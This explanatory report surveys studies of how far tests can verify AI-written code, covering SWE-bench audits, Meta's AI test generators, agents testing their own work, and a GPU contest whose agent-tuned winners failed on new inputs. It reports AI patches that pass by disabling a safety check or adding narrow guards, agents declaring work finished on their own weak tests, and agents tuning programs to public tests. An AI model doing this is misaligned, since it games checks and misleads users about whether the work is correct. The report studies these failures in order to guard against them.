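The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four patches ready to merge. Most of that work concerns upkeep rather than correctness. Both projects have stricter rules than most software projects do. One functional error in four patches is too little evidence to estimate how common such errors are. METR excluded several other runs because the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

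### How many passing fixes are wrong

Several research groups have looked for functional errors directly by testing the passing patches more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, including those the grader skips, on 877 passing patches from three AI tools. This exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%. They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the human fix and fail with the AI one, or the reverse. They found such a test for 29.6% of the patches.

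A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand. They found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were certainly right. For the other 51, the issue didn't contain enough detail to decide. One issue, for instance, was about an error when saving a figure to a file. The AI patch discarded the part of the figure that caused the error, while the human fix made that part available again after loading. The issue didn't specify either behaviour. Counting only the certain errors, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

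In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher figure with a more aggressive method. They had GPT-5 write tests for the lines of code that each fix affects. GPT-5 then wrote plausible but deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to reject them. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches by the 30 best agents on the public leaderboard, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

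| Audit | How it looked for errors | Passing patches judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, as reported by Yu and colleagues | extra AI-written tests | 1.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | the project's remaining tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | comparison with the human fix, then inspection | about 11% |
| Yu and colleagues | tests aimed at plausible wrong patches | 19.8% |

UTBoost was an earlier attempt at the same job, and its low figure mainly shows that general extra tests find little. The gap between 11% and 20% is harder to interpret because the agents differ, as does the treatment of unclear cases. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, an issue in Django, a web framework, asked for a new way of passing a password to a database program. The human fix also converts the password to text first. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.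 The new tests rejected these patches because they fail if the password is a number. One could reasonably object that the issue never mentioned numbers.

Yu and colleagues knew that their tests could demand too much, so they inspected all 500 tasks and corrected the 53 whose tests required details of the human fix. Excluding those tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections, so the result doesn't depend on them. Still, 11% is closer to a minimum, and 20% is closer to the figure a strict reader of the requirements would give.

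These figures also allow an estimate of the miss rate, the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. On average, the 30 agents passed about 74% of the tasks, including about 15% of all tasks where the patch was wrong by Yu and colleagues' standard. If the original tests rejected no correct patches, the 26% that failed were also wrong. That makes 41% of all patches wrong, and the tests accepted about 36% of those. The same calculation from Wang and colleagues' numbers gives 13%. Either rate is high for a check that is supposed to keep an AI's wrong patches out of a widely used library.

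### Tests that reject correct fixes

The original tests also reject correct patches. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found a serious flaw in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test has run.

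The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier put the share at 5–10%, partly because three people had screened each task. METR's maintainers had reviewed patches that failed the tests for 27 issues and found an acceptable patch for only one. These results don't really conflict, since OpenAI picked tasks that its model kept failing, and unfair tests are most common among those. But if some of the patches the tests rejected were right, there were fewer wrong patches, and the true miss rates are somewhat higher than 13% and 36%.

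OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the human fixes from memory, because the projects are public and were in their training data. A model that remembers the original code can guess a name like `get_annotation`, so it passes where an equally good programmer who hadn't seen the code would fail. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a new bug. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

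That benchmark has harder problems, but it turned out to have similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Most of the faults again penalize correct solutions, but on 4–9% of the tasks the tests cover so little that an incomplete fix can pass. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of the tasks, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

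### Results on newer models

Nobody has repeated METR's blind review with the models of late 2026. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers wrote its tasks and listed what would make them refuse a change, such as a wrong result, a slow program or edits to unrelated files. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Other solutions get a score that also reflects style and readability.

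In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* reported scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and 28.6% for the next model. Even an acceptable solution can lose points for style, so these scores are not merge rates. The tasks are deliberately hard and leave out requirements that a careful programmer would infer. For example, if a report describes a bug in one function and a sibling function has the same bug, the model should fix both. Cognition chose the tasks and the scoring, so the exact scores are less reliable than the finding that strong models still fall well short.

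The work on FrontierCode also gives some reason to doubt human fixes as a standard. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and checks of those merged changes often found cases they handled badly. One contained a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. An audit that treats the human fix as correct will sometimes mark an AI patch wrong because it doesn't repeat a mistake in that fix.

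*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) separates the two standards more cleanly. Li built 303 repair tasks around requirements from real review comments and wrote separate tests for functionality and for the reviewers' requirements. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of these, about a third, broke a reviewer's requirement. A project could add tests for reviewers' requirements to its own suite, which would automate part of the maintainers' judgement.

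Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that AI plays a part in about 80% of the pull requests it receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he reports that early AI fixes were wrong or superficial but that within a year new ones were roughly right, though this is one person's impression of one project. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The agents' work had passed whatever tests and review each project used, but its odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high as those for people's work. In about 70% of cases, the same agent supplied the fix.

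### What passing tests establish about a new fix

A regression suite checks behaviour that somebody once thought worth protecting. A patch that passes has preserved that behaviour on the tested inputs. Running the whole suite rather than a few files takes little extra effort for what it catches, but even the whole suite can miss damage to existing behaviour. Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues confirmed as wrong, 11 had damaged something unrelated to the issue, and 11 of the 22 passed every test the project had.

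The regression tests already passed while the bug was there, so they show almost nothing about the new behaviour. To test that, the benchmark also uses tests written by the programmer who fixed the bug. A team that gives an AI an unsolved bug doesn't have those tests yet. Somebody has to write them, and if the same AI does, they may contain the same misreadings as its patch. In this respect, the benchmark's check is stronger than the one most teams have when a new patch arrives.

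Even when programmers write a test for the reported bug, they normally want to confirm that the fix they have in mind works, not to rule out every wrong fix. The SymPy patch passed such a test by disabling the safety check.

For an ordinary bug, the cases that a test leaves out may be rare enough to tolerate until a user reports one, but if the bug is a security vulnerability, an attacker will search for those cases. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the vulnerability without wrongly changing the program's behaviour, and few met this standard. Some of the failed patches added a narrow guard that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place, and others blocked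 only some of the ways to reach it.

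## AI-written tests at Meta and the filters they pass

An AI can also write the tests that a new bug fix lacks, but then something has to check those tests. Meta has done this on a large scale. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, a tool that adds to the tests Meta's engineers have already written for its Android apps. The engineers group their tests into test classes, each covering one part of an app. A language model receives a test class, usually with the code it tests, and writes extra tests for it.

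### Four filters

Each new test first has to compile. The tool then runs it five times and discards it if it fails even once. Repeating the run removes flaky tests, which can pass or fail even when nothing has changed. Next, the tool discards the test unless it reaches a line of the app that no existing test reaches. Finally, an engineer reviews it like any other proposed change.

Meta tried the three automatic filters on 86 test classes from Instagram:

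| Filter | Test classes with at least one new test left |
|---|---|
| Compiles | 75% |
| Passes five times out of five | 57% |
| Covers a new line | 25% |

The paper's abstract presents these figures as shares of tests, but in the results section they are shares of test classes, and a class is counted as a success if any of many attempts succeeded. Single attempts succeeded much less often. When Meta used the tool more widely, 1,321 of 32,531 attempts, about 4%, produced a test that passed all three filters.

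Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed. In the largest trial, on Facebook, they accepted 144 of 280 tests and rejected 64. Nobody reviewed another 61, and Meta withdrew the remaining 11.

Meta can tolerate so many failures because the automatic filters use only computing time and are almost perfectly accurate at what they are meant to measure. But they don't measure whether a test is any good. An engineer rejected one AI-written test that ran a half-finished function and had only a reminder where it should have compared the result with the right answer. The test had compiled and covered new lines, and it had passed every time because a test that compares nothing fails only if the program crashes.

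### Why a bad test does little harm

Tests are not part of the app that people install. TestGen-LLM doesn't change the app's code and keeps every existing test, so a useless new test can't break the app or weaken the other tests. A useless test wastes some computing time whenever it runs and some of an engineer's time if it later fails for no good reason. A faulty patch that gets through review changes what users receive, so the same miss rate would be much more serious for patches.

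This changes if something else relies on the test. An agent may write a test while fixing a bug and then adjust the fix until the test passes. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that a wrong expectation in such a test can misdirect the repair. The mistake then ends up in the product.

### Tests that confirm existing bugs

The second filter keeps only tests that pass on today's code. If that code has a bug, the filter rejects a test that expects the right answer and lets through one that expects the wrong answer. Alshahwan and colleagues recognised that a failing test may have found a fault, but they thought it more likely that the test itself was wrong, and the tool can't distinguish the two cases. The surviving tests can warn engineers when a later change alters the app's behaviour. If that change fixes the bug, though,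 a test that expects the old, wrong answer will fail and make the fix look like a mistake.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often models write tests that confirm a bug. They took 318 faulty functions from open-source Java projects, along with the corrected versions, and had 11 models write tests for them. A test confirms the bug if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one, and exposes the bug if it does the opposite.

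One of the functions checks whether two pieces of text are the same. Java can store text in more than one kind of object, and the faulty version returns "false" for two copies of "abc" stored in different kinds of object. A model given the faulty code wrote a test that requires "false".

| What the model saw | Tests confirming the bug | Tests exposing the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
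| Corrected code | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Faulty code and an AI-written description of it | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| The description alone | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| A description written after looking for bugs | 1.9% | 5.0% |

Each model wrote on average 138 tests that confirmed a bug in the faulty code and 104 that exposed one. A filter like Meta's second, which keeps only tests that pass, would keep all 138 and discard all 104. About 6% of the tests that passed on the faulty code confirmed its bug. That share would be much lower in ordinary software, since every function in this study was faulty. A reviewer might also catch some of the tests that confirm bugs.

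Better models may not help much. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from corrected code also tended to write the most bug-confirming tests from faulty code, probably because they followed the given code more closely. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages may have changed.

Hiding the code did help, as the last two rows show. A model reads the faulty code and describes what the function is meant to do, and a new request then asks for tests based only on that description. This works because the description often leaves the bug out. When Zhao and colleagues checked the descriptions by two of the models, 15% and 21% still contained the bug, and 62% and 47% described the right behaviour. The variant that looks for bugs first also raised the share of tests that failed on both versions of the code, from 16% to 18%. But even the best description is no use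 if the tool discards every failing test, so somebody has to look at the failures.

AI-written tests can catch more bugs than human ones. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests from a model that had relevant project information caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing tests caught five. The comparison favours the model because its tests were written as part of fixing a bug, while the human tests were general.

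### Planting faults to test the tests

Line coverage shows that a test runs a line, but the test might still pass if that line were wrong. Mutation testing can reveal this by running the test on deliberately altered copies of the program, called mutants. A test that fails on a mutant has "killed" it. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a mutant changes this to more than 50. A test with an order of 80 euros runs the right line but passes on both versions. A test with an order of exactly 50 euros fails on the mutant and so kills it.

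*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a tool that decides which tests to write by using mutants, which are copies of the code with a deliberately planted bug. Meta applied ACH to privacy by giving a language model an example of an earlier privacy bug and asking it to plant similar bugs in a part of the app. ACH kept a mutant only if it compiled and passed all the existing tests, which meant those tests would have missed the bug. The model then had to write a test that passes on the real code and fails on the mutant.

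From 10,795 parts of Meta's apps, the model wrote 31,677 mutants, and 9,095 of them passed the existing tests. Many of these were useless because they behaved like the original. People checked a sample of 381 and found that 93 differed from the original only in a comment, which the computer ignores. One such comment described a bug that the model hadn't added. ACH tried to remove the useless mutants to save time, which left 4,660. Any it missed did little harm, because no test can pass on the original and fail on a program that behaves the same way.

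ACH produced 571 new tests. Nearly half of them, 277, covered no new lines, so TestGen-LLM would have discarded them. ACH's tests killed about 15% of the mutants that behaved differently from the original code, compared with 2.4% for TestGen-LLM's tests.

Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) describes ACH's tests as "guaranteed to catch those mutants". The guarantee holds, but a mutant is a planted fault and may not resemble one that would occur in practice. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed but judged only 36% even possibly relevant to privacy. They often accepted the others because they covered a tricky edge case or untested code. ACH also requires its tests to pass on the current code, so, like TestGen-LLM's tests, they can assert buggy behavior as correct.

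Mutation scores have also been used to compare AI-written tests with human-written ones. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), a Claude agent's tests killed 75% of the mutants, compared with 55% for OpenAI's Codex and 57% for people. It isn't clear how well these scores predict whether tests will catch real bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found a strong link between such scores and bug detection when the model had seen correct code, but Hamidi and colleagues found that this link did not hold for faults in AI-written code.

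### Tests that are supposed to fail

Meta's next tool, described in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), keeps tests that pass on the code before a proposed change and fail afterwards. Such a test proves that the change altered the program's behaviour, but not whether the engineer intended it to.

In the most successful version, a language model reads the change, its title and its summary, then guesses the change's purpose and lists what could go wrong. The model plants each of these faults in the old code and writes tests that catch them. The tool then runs the tests on the real change. About 6.4% of the tests failed, compared with 2% or less for tests made with the two older tools.

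Most of these failures are false alarms, so fixed rules and several AI judges sort them before a person looks at any. For example, a change in behaviour is suspicious when the engineer only meant to reorganize the code. If the test program itself crashed, the failure probably means nothing. This sorting cut the human work by about 70%. Becker and colleagues report that the judges identified false alarms with 98% precision, but note that high precision is easy to achieve when nearly all the alarms are false.

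In September and October 2025, the team contacted engineers about 41 of the failures. Eight turned out to be real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other 33 each took engineers a few minutes at most, because the team told them what had changed and asked whether they had expected it, rather than asking them to read a test. Eight bugs from 41 messages is a good result, though it doesn't show how many faulty changes the tool missed.

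The tests can be thrown away after use, so nobody has to maintain them. Meta (2026) presents this as an advantage now that AI agents produce code so quickly. But the tool treats the old code as correct, so it can catch a bug that a change introduces but not one that was already there.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

Coding agents usually write tests for their own programs and, once those tests pass, report that the work is finished. These tests repeat the agent's misreadings of the task, and they can also leave out parts that the agent understood correctly.

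In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the tests that agents wrote for their own code barely lowered the chance of an unnoticed mistake. Ten agents worked through 280 series of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code from the one before. Only 51% of the series ended with a program that passed all the hidden tests. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. When the agents reviewed finished code instead, their verdicts were right only 53% of the time.

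Even minimal outside information helped. When the agent was told only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work, the share of successful series rose to 59%. However, the repairs also increased the share of series in which a request broke something that used to work. Without such messages, agents seldom find their earlier mistakes. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents extend software features step by step, and after a failed step the agents overlooked the error 95% of the time.

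A fresh conversation removes some of the dependence. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, this raised the share of faults caught from about 14% to 25%. *Who Verifies the Builder?* tested the idea on three small web services written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 46 faults planted in correct versions of them:

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the program | 85.1% |
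| The same model in a fresh conversation | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh conversation | 85.1% |

In the fresh conversation, the model wrote its first tests from the specification alone, before seeing the program. The tests from the original conversation had missed faults in behavior that the program got right but nobody had thought to test. For example, the program correctly kept each user's place in a long list of documents after a new login, but its author's tests never checked this.

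These percentages are much higher than 25%, but all of Claude's programs were correct, so there was no misreading that the tests could repeat. The study therefore shows that a fresh conversation helps with forgotten cases, but it can't show whether it helps with misunderstandings, for which the 25% is the better guide. Switching to another company's model didn't help here, but that may be because GPT-5.5 was the weaker tester.

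The software that ran the experiment's tests also called some of them incorrectly, so they failed on every program, including the correct one. This mistake accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had first counted as wrong. A rule that released only programs passing every test would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases before the mistake was fixed, and still in eight afterward.

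A better specification gives the tester something to rely on besides the code. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) recommends a short list of rules, each of which becomes one test. In its experiments, tests written this way caught more bugs and raised fewer false alarms, because the model no longer had to guess what should happen in unusual cases. However, when Hamidi and colleagues supplied inputs that triggered the faults and used a written description to correct the expected results, the tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults.

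The most independent evidence comes from people and programs that had no part in writing the code. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a large program for building other software, and it passed all the tests they wrote for it. But at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Trying it on more demanding software exposed missing features that the agents' tests did not cover, and adding them took about another week.

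## A programming contest whose winners failed on new inputs

In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, a community of people who program graphics processors (GPUs), held four contests for fast linear algebra programs. The organizers invited entries from "you and your agents" and wrote the tests themselves, so no entrant's AI was checking its own work. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) ran the leading entries on new inputs and report the results in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*.

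### What the entries had to compute

The main audit covers the second of two contests in QR factorization, which splits a square matrix *A* into the product of two matrices, *Q* and *R*. The columns of *Q* have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and *R* has only zeros below its diagonal. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (4, 2) is the product of a *Q* with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) and an *R* with rows (5, 2.2) and (0, 0.4). The zeros make systems of equations easy to solve, because the last row of *R* gives one unknown directly and each row above it gives one more.

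Computers round numbers as they calculate, so *Q* and *R* are only approximately right. The contest's checker required every returned number to be finite and then applied two tolerances:

‖*R* − *Q*ᵀ*A*‖ ≤ 20*n*ε‖*A*‖

‖*Q*ᵀ*Q* − *I*‖ ≤ 100*n*ε

Here *n* is the number of rows, *Q*ᵀ is *Q* with rows and columns swapped, and *I* is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The bars stand for the size of a matrix, defined as the largest sum of absolute values in any column. ε, about 0.00000012, reflects the precision of the arithmetic. The first left-hand side measures how far *Q* and *R* are from reproducing *A*, and the second measures how far the columns of *Q* are from being perpendicular and of length one. Both would be zero with exact factors. For a matrix with 512 rows, the first tolerance allows an error of about 0.12% of the size of *A*.

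This check measures the accuracy that users need and doesn't require the right answer. Its weakness is that the tolerances grow with *n*. Fountoulakis and colleagues rounded the input to 8 significant bits instead of 24 before calling a reliable routine, which should ruin the accuracy. On matrices with 1,024 or more rows, the checker still accepted 401 of 450 results.

Each entry had to pass 22 test cases. The contest then timed it on 12 more and checked those results too. Entries that passed everything were ranked by speed. The winner took 1.22 milliseconds, 107 times faster than the baseline, chipmaker NVIDIA's standard QR routine.

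Two participants, both new to QR, have described how they worked. In *Auto-research with codex*, sankalp reports making more than 1,500 submissions in 14 days with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and finishing 12th of 183. The other participant ran nearly 2,000 experiments with coding agents in 15 days and finished fifth. The audit does not show how much of each entry AI wrote.

### Results on new inputs

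Fountoulakis and colleagues tested the five fastest entries with the contest's input generator and checker, on the same model of GPU. For each of the seven matrix sizes that the contest had timed, they generated ten kinds of matrix at five levels of numerical difficulty with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 cases. Some settings have no effect on some kinds of matrix, so only 945 of the inputs were distinct.

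| Entry | Failures in the 12 timed cases | Failures in the 1,050 new cases | Kinds of matrix with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 155 (14.8%) | 9 of 10 |
| 2nd | 0 | 46 (4.4%) | 2 of 10 |
| 3rd | 0 | 327 (31.1%) | 9 of 10 |
| 4th | 0 | 3 (0.3%) | 1 of 10 |
| 5th | 0 | 357 (34.0%) | 10 of 10 |
| Standard routine | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

Some of the winner's failures are easy to notice. A matrix is rank-deficient if at least one column is a linear combination of the others. On every such matrix with 32, 176 or 352 rows, the winner returned infinities or other values that are not ordinary numbers. A finite result outside the tolerance is more dangerous because it looks like any other answer.

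The audit used slightly newer versions of some software than the contest did, and nobody reran the failing QR tests in a fresh environment. Neither is likely to explain the result, since the same entries passed all the timed cases in the audit's set-up and the standard routine passed every test. However, the audit covers only the fastest entries, which in a speed contest are the most likely to have benefited from shortcuts. Slower entries may have been written more carefully.

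### Why 34 passes meant so little

If the contest's 34 cases had been a random sample of the audit's inputs, a program that fails 14.8% of those inputs would have passed all 34 with probability 0.852³⁴, or about 0.4%. The chance is about three in a million for the third entry and below one in a million for the fifth, but 22% for the second and 91% for the fourth. Even with a random sample, passing all 34 cases is weak evidence, because it can't rule out an 8% failure rate with 95% confidence.

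The calculation is only a rough guide because the two sets of inputs contain different mixes of matrices. The audit weights every kind of matrix equally at every size, whereas seven of the 12 timed cases were dense matrices filled with random numbers, one for each size. sankalp mentions other kinds only for 512 and 1,024 rows. The winner's rank-deficient failures therefore occurred at sizes where the timed cases seem to have contained only dense matrices, and part of the gap between the contest and the audit is due to this poor coverage.

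The way entrants used the tests also contributed to the failures. Test inputs are a fair sample only if they had no influence on the program, but entrants used them to choose which versions to keep. Participants could submit almost as often as they liked, and after each run they received the timings for each size. An agent changes the program, submits it, and keeps the change if the program passes and runs faster. A change that breaks only untested inputs will pass, and it may well be faster, because difficult matrices take extra work to handle correctly. After a thousand rounds, the program can have lost much of the code that only untested inputs need. This is worse than the blind retrying described by the resampling formula, because each attempt builds on the last one that passed, so undetected errors can accumulate.

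The same pressure applies to accuracy. sankalp repeatedly asked the agent for numerical tricks that would use up the allowed numerical error. The organizers made the checker stricter between the two QR contests, and this change shows how close some entries were to the old limit. When Fountoulakis and colleagues reran the winner of the first contest on the timed inputs, it passed all 19 evaluations under the old checker and failed 15 of them under the new one.

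Four of the five audited entries also handled the generator's inputs as special cases. People tune programs to a public test without AI too, but few would try 1,500 versions by hand in two weeks.

*How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (Demmel, Henry and colleagues, 2026) describes an unnamed contest in the same operation that drew 15,000 submissions. The organizers invited the fastest entrants to an event, and one declined, saying he had read neither the problem nor the code his AI had written. Others then ran some of the leading programs on matrix sizes missing from the tests, and the programs crashed. The GPU MODE audit used only sizes that the contest had timed, so it could not have found this kind of failure.

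### The other contests

Fountoulakis and colleagues also audited the top five entries in the first QR contest and in two other contests. One was for Cholesky factorization, which splits certain symmetric matrices into a triangular matrix and its mirror image. The other was for eigendecomposition, which finds the directions that a symmetric matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips.

| Contest | Entries that failed their own timed cases | Entries that failed on new inputs | Entries whose failures recurred in reruns |
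|---|---|---|---|
| QR, first round | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not rerun |
| QR, second round | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not rerun |
| Cholesky | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Eigendecomposition | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Of the 20 entries, 18 failed at least once. The first-round QR entries failed between 3 and 245 of the 1,050 cases even under their own, looser checker. One Cholesky entry failed 85 inputs and then passed all 15 reruns, and nobody knows why. A program can give different results on the same input, for instance because it chooses its method based on the available hardware, so passing once doesn't guarantee that it will pass again.

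NVIDIA's standard eigendecomposition routine also failed the checker on 38 inputs and stopped with an error on two more. The audit left these inputs out because, in the Cholesky and eigendecomposition contests, it counted an entry's failure only on inputs where the standard routine passed.

Two other audits looked at GPU programs that AI certainly wrote. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) examined 2,638 programs from a public collection whose own test had apparently accepted them. Such tests typically try a few random inputs of one fixed size. Of these programs, 39.5% had faults that would count as errors at any tolerance. Most of the faulty programs turned an infinity or an undefined value into an ordinary number, which can hide an earlier error. Some may never have been meant to handle such values, and without the check for these values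 the figure drops to 8.7%.

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six automatic checkers for AI-written GPU programs. Of the programs that each checker accepted and the audit could assess, 52–67% failed the audit. These rates are not estimates for ordinary AI output, because the collection included deliberately constructed cases and the audit also counted forbidden uses of existing libraries as failures. The study is more useful for showing the tradeoff in using a stricter check. When the researchers used their audit to select programs for 232 tasks, at most 3.2% of the selected programs were unsafe, compared with 15–41% for the existing checkers. But the audit found an acceptable program for only 27% of the tasks, while the existing checkers delivered one for 40–91%.

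### Fresh inputs and a trusted fallback

The simplest remedy is to test each finished program on inputs its author has never seen. If a program fails 14.8% of the time, 19 random inputs give a 95% chance of finding a failure. The fourth entry failed three times in 1,050, so the same chance requires about 1,000 inputs.

If entrants can submit without limit, a faulty program can eventually pass by luck, even when every submission is tested on new inputs. With 34 new inputs each time, a program that fails 14.8% of them would still pass about six or seven times in 1,500 attempts. The organizers would therefore need a final draw after submissions close, with one attempt per entry. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of input the generator produces. Demmel and colleagues instead publish tests designed to be hard to game, but they have no proof that this works.

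A program can also hand difficult inputs to a trusted routine, as the fourth entry did. The audit counted an output as a fallback if it was identical to the standard routine's. Every output counted this way passed, but that was almost certain to happen because the standard routine passed on every input. The weak point is the rule for when to fall back. On three inputs, the fourth entry relied on its own fast methods and got the answer wrong.

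NVIDIA's cuBLAS library uses a similar rule for matrix multiplication. It has a fast method built from low-precision arithmetic, and it switches to the standard method if the numbers vary too widely in size. Demmel and colleagues gave the library matrices with an extreme range, and it switched correctly. When they supplied false information about the range, the library made the same large errors as a fast method without a fallback.

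### Checking each answer as the program runs

A program can check each answer it computes instead of predicting which inputs are difficult. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea, called program checking, in the late 1980s. The check shows only whether that answer is right, not whether the program works in general. Alan Turing had used a related method in 1948, as Fountoulakis and colleagues recount. To judge a computed inverse *B* of a matrix *A*, he multiplied the two and used the product's difference from the identity matrix *I* to bound the error in *B*.

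The contest's two tolerances could serve as such a check, since they need only the input and the output. But computing them in full requires whole matrix multiplications, which would use up much of the time saved. A method by Rūsiņš Freivalds tests whether *AB* = *C* with much less computation, by picking a random vector *x* and comparing *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. For *n* × *n* matrices, this takes about 3*n*² multiplications instead of the *n*³ needed to compute *AB* in the ordinary way, or 3 million instead of a billion when *n* is 1,000.

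Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty program returns a matrix *C* with 51 instead of 50. With *x* = (1, 1), *A*(*Bx*) is (41, 93) and *Cx* is (41, 94), so the check catches the error. With *x* = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the check misses it. If each entry of *x* is 0 or 1 at random, the check misses this error half the time. In exact arithmetic, the chance of missing a wrong product is never more than half, so using eight independent vectors reduces it to at most 1 in 256. To check a QR factorization of *A*, a program could compare *Q*(*Rx*) with *Ax*, and *Q*ᵀ(*Qx*) with *x*.

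Unlike the miss rate of a test suite, this limit does not depend on who or what wrote the program. The check picks its random vector after the program has produced its answer, so earlier tuning cannot fit the program to that vector.

Rounding weakens the guarantee because even a correct product shows a small difference, which the check must allow for. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that the check misses all errors below the chosen threshold. It also found that the check adds proportionally less arithmetic to the multiplication as matrices grow. A separate check must also read the large matrices from memory again, as *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) points out.

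A run-time check is most useful with a fallback. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes a system that recomputes any rejected result by a more trusted method and then checks it again. If the contest's winner ran this way and the standard routine had to recompute 14.8% of its answers, an average run at the contest's speeds would take about 21 milliseconds plus the time for the check, compared with 131 for the standard routine alone. The winner would lose most of its speed advantage but still be about six times faster, with far fewer wrong answers.

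### Proved error bounds

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Fountoulakis and colleagues are building a library of machine-checked theorems that limit how much rounding error a numerical method can accumulate. If a program's error exceeds a proved limit for its method, either the program or an assumption about its arithmetic is wrong. A program shouldn't be accepted just because its error stays within the limit, since worst-case limits are often very loose.

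So far, these theorems describe methods rather than the finished GPU programs. They also assume that no number is too large or too small for the computer to represent, and they don't yet cover infinities and undefined values like those the winning entry returned. Linear algebra still suits this work, partly because it meets three of the four conditions under which Krentsel and co-authors expect software to be easier to verify.

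Other researchers prove properties of the GPU program itself. *RESOLVE* (2026) describes a system that proves two programs follow the same algebraic formula but leaves rounding to tests. Such a proof would catch a formula that is wrong for some matrix sizes, but not a correct formula that loses too much accuracy. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) is stricter about rounding. Its checker rejected one AI-written program because the program's floating-point results could really differ from the reference, and the AI used that feedback to repair the program.

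## Two AI rewrites checked against an existing program

Most software has no equation to test its answers against, but when AI rewrites an existing program, developers can check the new program's output against the old one's. Two projects tried this kind of rewrite in February 2026. Ladybird, a new web browser, used AI to translate part of its JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, from C++ to Rust. Cloudflare, which hosts websites and carries their traffic, used AI to re-create Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Ladybird compared the output of its old and new code, while Cloudflare relied mainly on tests. Within days, outsiders found serious security holes in Cloudflare's version.

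### Ladybird's translation

Ladybird's founder directed the work, according to *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026). The team wanted a memory-safe language and began with the engine's front end, which is fairly self-contained. The front end splits a script into words and symbols, arranges them in a tree that shows which operation applies to what, and turns the tree into simple instructions called bytecode. The rest of the engine then runs the bytecode.

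Kling decided what to translate, in what order, and what the Rust code should look like. He guided Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts. Afterwards, several models searched the result for mistakes. The port took two weeks and came to about 25,000 lines. Kling estimates that it would have taken several months by hand.

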